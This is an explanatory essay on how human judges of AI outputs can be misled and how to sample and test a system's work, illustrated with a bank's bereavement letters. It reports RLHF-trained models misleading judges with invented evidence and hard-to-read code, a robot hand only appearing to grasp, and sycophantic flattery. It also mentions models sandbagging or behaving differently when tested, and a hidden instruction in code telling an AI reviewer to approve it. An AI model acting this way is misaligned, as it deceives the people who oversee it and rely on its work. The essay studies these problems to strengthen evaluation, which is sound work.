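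The link between a cue and quality can even reverse. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million scientific preprints. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. The study can't establish what caused this, and it relies on software that estimates from a paper's abstract whether a language model helped to write it. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

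Those cues failed because language models made good writing easy to produce, even though nobody had trained the models to win coding jobs or impress reviewers. Training on approval could do more damage, because it rewards whatever judges respond to, including cues they don't know they use.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In an early example from the 2017 project that produced the backflip, another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI, the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

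The people who approved these clips weren't necessarily careless, because a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look almost the same on a flat image. More judges watching the same clips would have increased confidence in the same wrong answer. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and let the judges tell a real grasp from a false one.

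### Training that made errors harder to find

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem with language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models with the same method used for the backflip, including a reward model that learns to imitate people's verdicts. The experiment tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

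They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model read a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues hired thirty-five people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten students with experience of the programming language Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes to decide, and could write their own tests and run the code. All the judges could earn more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers had dismissed applicants who did badly in a practice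 round, including those who simply agreed with the model.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on this task and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the results before and after training.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
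| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Judges' false accept rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly rose in any of the three cases. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the judges in the first column ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

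The judges' comments help explain the errors. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from the model before RLHF. But it passed every test the student wrote, while the earlier model's program often failed the first one.

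The reward for programming went to any program that passed the two simplest official tests. A critic could say that this was too weak to teach anything else, but it was weak in much the same way as the student judges were. Wen and colleagues chose it because the students wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, mostly simple ones. The reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, only slightly below the students' correlation with one another, which was 0.63.

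The researchers also repeated the training with a reward for being correct. The models then gave more correct outputs, and the judges' false accept rate rose much less. This suggests that the models had learned to mislead people because of the flawed reward rather than reward training in general.

The judges had three minutes, which was only enough time to search the passage for the relevant part. Reading all of it at a normal speed would take about a quarter of an hour. Many real evaluators spend even less time than these judges did, but the experiment can't show how well a careful reader would have done with an afternoon. The models were also small and are now old.

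### A failed replication

A more serious objection concerns the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and found that its code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the remaining text, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had little basis for telling whether it did. When the researchers reran the original training, the model gave the same answer, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

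They then repaired the setup for one of the three cases, question answering with the general reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text made a large difference. But even with the shortened texts, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original result seems to depend on the old model or the instructions as well.

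Wen's group replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. The reply is a fair defence of the reward model, since a bank's readers don't look up everything either, but a weaker defence of the shortened texts, because few developers would want to train a model to answer questions about passages it can't see.

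Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human judges. Wen's judges did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment is still good evidence that people can be fooled in this way, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces models that fool them. The programming result is also in some doubt, because about a third of the problems were cut short too, and the limit on program length may have pushed the model towards dense code that was hard to read. Nobody has yet rerun the programming part with these faults fixed.

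### Flattery

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for approval gives a system a reason to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. The clearest case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. It also describes a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preferences that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs.

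Agreement is a natural cue for quality. When a knowledgeable friend agrees with someone, that is some evidence that the person is right, because the friend would sometimes have disagreed. If a model agrees with nearly everyone, its agreement is very little evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed the user in 51% of a set of online forum disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

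In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, by 9% according to the 2025 preprint of the same name.

Cheng's models included GPT-4o and others of its generation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini, using instructions to vary its character. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were flattering to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to be accurate still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the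 most flattering one.

About 400 people then used these versions to discuss politics or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although the final emails were about equally good across all four. An evaluator ranking the versions by user satisfaction would have put the accurate one last.

The experiment shows what people reward, but not what training on those rewards would produce, because the differences between the versions came from instructions. People may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its accuracy. They didn't rate the flattering versions significantly above the ordinary one, so adding flattery doesn't always win more approval.

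*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warm had higher error rates than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on ordinary questions and 12 points when the user mentioned both a false belief and an emotion. Many of the bank's customers write messages that contain both. Suppose a son says that he misses his mother and that he has kept paying her gas bill with her card, which he assumes is fine. A draft that comforts him and agrees would probably please him more than one that tells him to stop.

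Systems can learn to please people in ways other than flattery. In a test described in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more common. Longer answers can please people too. Wen and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

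### Is there any point in reviewing AI-written code?

If people can't see the errors in an AI system's work, one response is to stop having them review it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that software teams should do this for most changes. He thinks human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, and proposes that a separate AI agent review it instead, with people stepping in only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky. He offers no new data, so the argument depends on its premises.

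He first claims that human reviewers were never good at finding serious faults. A 2015 study at Microsoft concluded that reviews mostly don't find deep errors in a program's logic, and other research found that comments about style and small improvements were the most common. But METR's maintainers caught changes that had passed the tests without solving the problem, so reviewers can evidently find such faults when they are paid to read carefully. Comments about style are also useful if the team has to maintain the code for years.

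He then argues that AI-written code makes the problem worse because it looks right even when it is subtly wrong, so people approve it without much thought. This is his strongest point. Wen's students misjudged 45.7% of the trained model's programs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though they could run the code. The performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied also support this argument, since maintainers had merged several that didn't make the software any faster. However, the students weren't maintainers and didn't know the code, and the model's training had the faults that Chandna and colleagues found.

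The volume of code is also a problem. If agents triple the number of changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a third as much attention. That is a good reason to stop reading everything, but the team could still read a random sample and all the changes that would do the most harm if wrong.

The weakest premise is that agents can already do the reviewing. Monperrus points out that they solve more than 80% of the problems on SWE-bench, but this measures how well they write code, and it relies on the same tests whose results METR's maintainers often rejected. He also cites research in which automated reviewers wrote comments about as good as people's, but the quality of those comments doesn't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

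Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree. That would help if their mistakes were independent, but the 14 judges in the Singapore study all missed some of the same errors. He also concedes that somebody could hide an instruction in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it, which wouldn't work on a human reviewer.

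His evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a quick human approval of AI-written code is worth little. A team that replaces it with an agent's approval still has to find out, from people or from later failures, how often the agent is wrong.

### What helps the judges

The formula for cues also gives a way to compare remedies. An aid is useful if it gives different results for good and bad outputs even after the system has trained on approval. Otherwise it makes the judges more confident without making them more accurate.

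Adding a second judge who relies on the same worthless cue increases confidence in the verdict but not its accuracy. In Wen's experiment, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the training, depending on the task, so a majority vote would have repeated most of the mistakes. Warnings don't seem to help much either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, and the reply influenced both groups about equally. Replacing a warm tone with a neutral one made no difference.

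Extra time helps if the judge can use it to look at something new. In the question-answering task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can evidently get these questions right when they have time to read the passage. If judges had spent ten more minutes with only the argument, they would probably have found it more persuasive. Tools, too, help if they let the judge check something new. Wen's students rarely tested a program with large numbers or complicated text, and the trained model's programs were good at passing simple tests. A few difficult tests would have exposed many of the errors, while more simple ones would only have made the students more confident.

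**Checking claims against sources** restores a valid cue, because a false claim can't match the record however well the system words it. In the repaired replication, the reward model also received a mark beside each quotation showing whether those words appeared in the story. The mark catches invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context, which Wen's models also used to defend wrong answers. The judge still has to read the lines around the quotation to catch those.

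Someone at the bank can look up the deadline for each letter. If the system learns to get deadlines right, a correct deadline will stop distinguishing good letters from bad ones, just as polish did. This doesn't harm the bank, because every family now gets the right date. A check is safest as a target when the system can pass it only by doing what the bank wants.

A second model can read an output and list its faults. This helps the reader if the critique names something she can check, such as a letter's promise of a payment from an account that the bank froze on Tuesday, but not if it only says that the letter seems careful and complete. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had tested few such aids on errors that mislead people, and named as an exception a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues of model-written critiques. An evaluator who tries this method should therefore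 test it on errors that her own readers have missed.

In a **debate**, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims. Wen and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, reported that debate made judgements more accurate. Debate seems most useful when it leads the judge to a passage she can read for herself, because a judge who can check nothing may just choose the better debater.

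**Planted errors.** The bank can mix letters containing known errors with the others and count how many of those errors its readers catch. This measures how far to trust the readers, though it doesn't help them see errors. Suppose they catch 30 of 40 planted errors (75%) and find 9 real errors in 300 ordinary letters. The bank would then estimate that the 300 letters contain about 12 real errors. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 60% to 86%.

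The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but they may well be easier. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on Wen's model it did little better than guessing. People may likewise be better at catching planted errors than real ones. If the bank's readers catch only half of the system's real errors, the estimate rises from 12 errors to 18. The bank should therefore plant errors that the system has actually made, found by checking the records or through a later complaint.

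**Waiting for outcomes.** A system can't improve an outcome just by sounding good, unless the outcome is itself a form of approval. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) report in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that employers on Freelancer.com began to rely more on workers' past jobs when a writing tool made cover letters less informative. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. But a valid cue can still be weak. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

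Outcomes also take time to appear. A family that receives a kind letter with the wrong deadline may thank the bank and have no reason to write again for weeks. To learn whether its letters work, the bank has to wait until the real deadline has passed and count how many families returned their documents on time.

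## What the judged outputs show about those nobody judged

The bereavement team reads only a small share of the letters. Even if all its verdicts are right, the bank still wants to know about the rest. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is a form of prediction, because anyone who calls a system fit for its purpose is predicting that it will do well enough on future cases. People often predict how a system will handle unseen cases by assuming that it groups cases as they do. If it writes well to widows, they expect it to write well to widowers, and if it copes with a complicated estate, they expect it to cope with a simple one. This assumption usually works for a new colleague, but it is less safe for an AI system.

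### Many patterns fit the same letters

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. He counts correctly to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and believes he is carrying on in the same way. In 1982, Saul Kripke made a similar argument with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both operations, so those answers can't settle whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. Many philosophers reject the sceptical conclusion about meaning that Kripke drew, but an evaluator needs only the logical point that any finite set of acceptable outputs fits many patterns, which agree on everything seen so far and disagree about something else.

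Suppose the team has read replies to two common kinds of message, long ones in which customers write about the death and short ones that only ask for an address. The system offered condolences in its replies to the long messages but not to the short ones, and the team approved of all the replies. At least two patterns for when to offer condolences fit these approvals.

| Customer's message | Has the team seen such a case? | Draft if the system responds to grief | Draft if it responds to length |
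|---|---|---|---|
| Long, about the death | Yes | Condolences | Condolences |
| Short, asks for an address | Yes | No condolences | No condolences |
| Short: "Mum died last night. What do I do?" | No | Condolences | No condolences |
| Long, a solicitor's list of twelve accounts | No | No condolences | Condolences |

The team would naturally assume the pattern in the third column, because that is how its own members decide. More letters like those in the first two rows would make the team more confident but would not help it tell the patterns apart.

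Covering every combination is rarely possible. Burden points out that the number of test cases needed rises exponentially with the number of ways cases can vary. If the bank's messages differed in just ten yes-or-no features, there would be 1,024 kinds.

### Stars, moons and hospital scans

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on cases like the ones a system learned from but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by their position instead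 of their appearance.

Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same sort could not have distinguished these rules from the intended one, and the network could not have inferred from the training pictures which rule the researchers intended. Geirhos and colleagues add that for complex problems the intended rule is mostly impossible to write down, so shortcuts are hardest to rule out on the tasks where an evaluator has to rely on human judgement.

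Shortcuts have also caused errors outside the laboratory. One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to make a reasonable guess based on how common pneumonia was there. Other image classifiers changed their answers after alterations too small for people to see, or classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Nobody had rewarded these systems for impressing a judge, so their shortcuts differ from the polish that a system learns from its readers' approval.

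### How language models extend what they have seen

Those examples are old and mostly involve images, but language models also generalise in ways people don't expect. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes experiments with a new verb. People who had met the verb in active sentences could then use it in passive ones, even without explicit evidence of its meaning. The models did consistently worse with the passive sentences than with the active ones. The practical importance is unclear, since few bank letters depend on a new verb, but a person who tested the models only on active sentences would have expected too much of them on passive ones.

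Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a game that closely resembles Wittgenstein's puzzle. A player sees up to four numbers that belong to some hidden concept, and says which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it too. The researchers compared people's answers with those of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. They also used a statistical model of how people play, which gives each concept $h$ that fits the examples $X$ a weight of

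$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

Here $P(h)$ is how plausible the concept was beforehand, $|h|$ is how many numbers it contains, and $n$ is the number of examples. The examples 2 and 8 fit both the even numbers, of which there are 50, and the powers of two, of which there are six, from 2 to 64. If both concepts were equally plausible beforehand, powers of two are now $(50/6)^2$, or about 69, times as likely. The formula suggests that people rarely run into Kripke's problem with one another because they start with similar ideas about which concepts are plausible, and those concepts don't include "quus".

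When shown one number, people also accepted some nearby numbers and some that fit the same rule, such as being a multiple of 5, while o1-mini accepted little except the number itself. By the fourth example, this difference had mostly disappeared, and the statistical model fitted o1-mini's answers about as well as it fitted people's. o1-mini is now an old model, so the game would be worth repeating with a current one.

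The wording of a request can also matter. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subjects, and the association survives many rounds of training. If a customer asks about probate in the way people usually report a lost card, the answer might therefore be worse than if they had used the usual phrasing for a probate question, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

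*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a short exam can work for people and fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. A person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. If models can misunderstand the concept in ways people don't, passing the keystone is much weaker evidence that they understand it.

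In a test of this, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But the models often failed to use the concepts they had defined. They got 40% of the tasks wrong when they had to produce or edit an example. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as 55% on a scale where 100% means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

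The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably write better rhymes. The argument also depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who memorises a chapter the night before a history exam and gets a better mark than a classmate who tried to understand it, so exams don't always detect human shortcuts either.

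### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely the model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from school subjects to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely.

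They then trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate people's revisions, and compared the imitated expectations with the real performance of eight models. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a person's confidence that the answer will be correct, the score for a question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

so people score well by being confident about correct answers and doubtful about wrong ones. The number $\alpha$ is the relative weight of the wrong answers. A weight of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever they were more than 50% confident, and a weight of 99 suits someone who would insist on 99%. The researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

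| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | .466 | .392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | .512 | .381 |
| GPT-4 | .569 | .379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when mistakes carried little weight and last when they carried the most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a few good answers from a large model can make people overconfident about it. The ranking in the last column is weak evidence for that, because it rests on differences of about one point, 500 sampled pairs of questions and imitated beliefs. It seems more important that all the scores are low. When mistakes have a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people would be about questions the model gets wrong, and a score of .38 means they would still be about 60% confident in the model on those questions.

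A better model can even do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. If users notice the first model's limits, they give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. If they conclude that the second model is good at mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

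People predict how well an AI will do a task largely from how hard the task is for humans. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that were harder for people, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's answers. In a second experiment, people did better than the AI on one set of problems and much worse on another. After 60 rounds of choosing a person or the AI and seeing the result, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

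The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually helpful. Some answers were misunderstandings a person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were on an unrelated subject, such as baby food. Parents rated both kinds as equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes later chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. A bank that drops a system after one bizarre letter may also be rejecting a good one.

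A newer paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less of this effect. In its experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Participants may have seen the pattern of errors easily because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, an aid that parents who read a few chatbot answers did not have.

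People also expect a system to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, and people with more experience of AI predicted no better. The head of the bereavement team may therefore be poor at predicting what the system will do with a message she hasn't tried, even if she is good at judging the reply.

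### People are judged from samples too

Nobody can watch a job candidate handle every possible letter either. Burden's example is the university entrance test, which covers a tiny part of what a student will have to do and is useful only because it predicts the rest. People and animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint.

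Machines also resemble people in some ways. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* reports a study in which language models handled unfamiliar words by analogy with stored examples, much as people do, rather than by strict grammatical rules. In vision, people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, so they too use the background, although they depend on it much less than the networks did. Because of these similarities, a language model's next answer is not completely unpredictable.

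The difference is one of degree, and there is a little direct evidence of its size. In a follow-up, Vafa and colleagues had people predict answers to chemistry and logic questions without telling them whether a person or a model had given the answers. Their more confident predictions were more often right when the answers came from a person, but confidence and accuracy were only loosely related when the answers came from a model. The follow-up used answers from just 15 people and only two kinds of question, so it is suggestive at best, but He, Shorrer and Xia likewise found that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than GPT-4o's.

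### Five hundred letters without a fault

Random sampling gets round much of this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to know which pattern the system follows. Suppose the bank picks 500 letters at random from those the system writes in a month, and the team finds none of them unacceptable. By the formula that showed why twelve letters are too few, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{500}$ if a share $p$ of all the letters is unacceptable. The highest value of $p$ that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

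$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

So the upper bound, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of letters in the sample. The true share may well be zero, but the sample is also consistent with 6,000 unacceptable letters in every million. Bringing the bound down to one in 10,000 would mean reading about 30,000 letters without finding a fault, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

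This calculation assumes that the team notices every unacceptable letter. If the planted errors suggest that the team catches only three quarters of them, the bound rises from 0.6% to 0.8%. The bound for a particular group of customers is much higher. If 25 of the 500 letters went to solicitors, up to 11% of all letters to solicitors could be unacceptable.

Above all, the bound covers only letters that come from the same source as the sample. Suppose the system always fails when the dead person lived abroad, which is the case for one letter in 1,000. A sample of 500 would probably include no such letter. The bank would report a bound of 0.6%, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1%. Then the bank takes over a competitor with many customers overseas, and these cases rise to one letter in 20. Now 5% of letters are unacceptable, about eight times the bound, although neither the system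 nor the team's judgement has changed.

### Looking where the patterns differ

The best sample therefore comes from real use. Staff who make up test messages will mostly think of the same kinds that the system's developers probably had in mind. Sampling from real use also helps because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, warn that a model could deliberately perform below its ability. The bank should keep drawing a few letters every week, because it can learn little from a March sample about the messages that arrive after a change in inheritance law.

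A random sample contains few of the cases that would distinguish one pattern from another, so the bank also needs to look for them. Geirhos and colleagues exposed their network's shortcut by moving the shapes. The bank can run a similar test on the condolences by writing short messages full of grief and long ones without any. The head of the team can list features that usually occur together in the bank's mail, such as a distressed tone and a recent death, and ask for messages that have one without the other. The results show what kind of mistake is possible, but not how often it happens.

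The team can also test changes that shouldn't matter. Someone can take 100 real messages and add a spelling mistake, swap the order of two sentences, replace "Mum" with "my mother", or turn a question into a complaint. The team then judges the drafts for the original and changed messages without knowing which is which. Language models often write something different each time, so the bank should also run the unchanged messages twice. Suppose the team's verdicts differ on 4 of 100 pairs when nothing has changed. If they differ on 15 when the spelling has changed, the spelling probably matters, but if they differ on only 6, the bank has learned very little about the effect of spelling.

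The bank has to do all this again when the model changes, including when the provider replaces it or somebody rewrites its instructions. The old sample came from a different system, and assuming that a newer version will be at least as good in every respect is another guess about how the system groups its cases. Experience may not make such guesses more reliable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites research in which people's predictions of AI performance became less reliable as the systems became more capable. The bank can save some work by running last month's messages through the new version and first reviewing the drafts that changed most, but it still needs a fresh random sample to estimate the new rate.

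The bank's claims about its system should match what it sampled. Barnett and Thiergart, who have catastrophic risks in mind, argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and that, if they can't justify them, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests. Applied strictly to a bank, this rule would make it hard to send any letter that nobody had read, since no one can prove that next month's customers will resemble this month's. But the bank can still state its assumptions. Rather than claim that its system writes acceptable letters, it could more usefully report that two members of the team read 500 letters, chosen at random from those the current version wrote in September, and found none unacceptable. It should add that the sample included 25 letters to solicitors and none about a death abroad, so that a manager knows to have someone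 check the first letter about a death in Spain.
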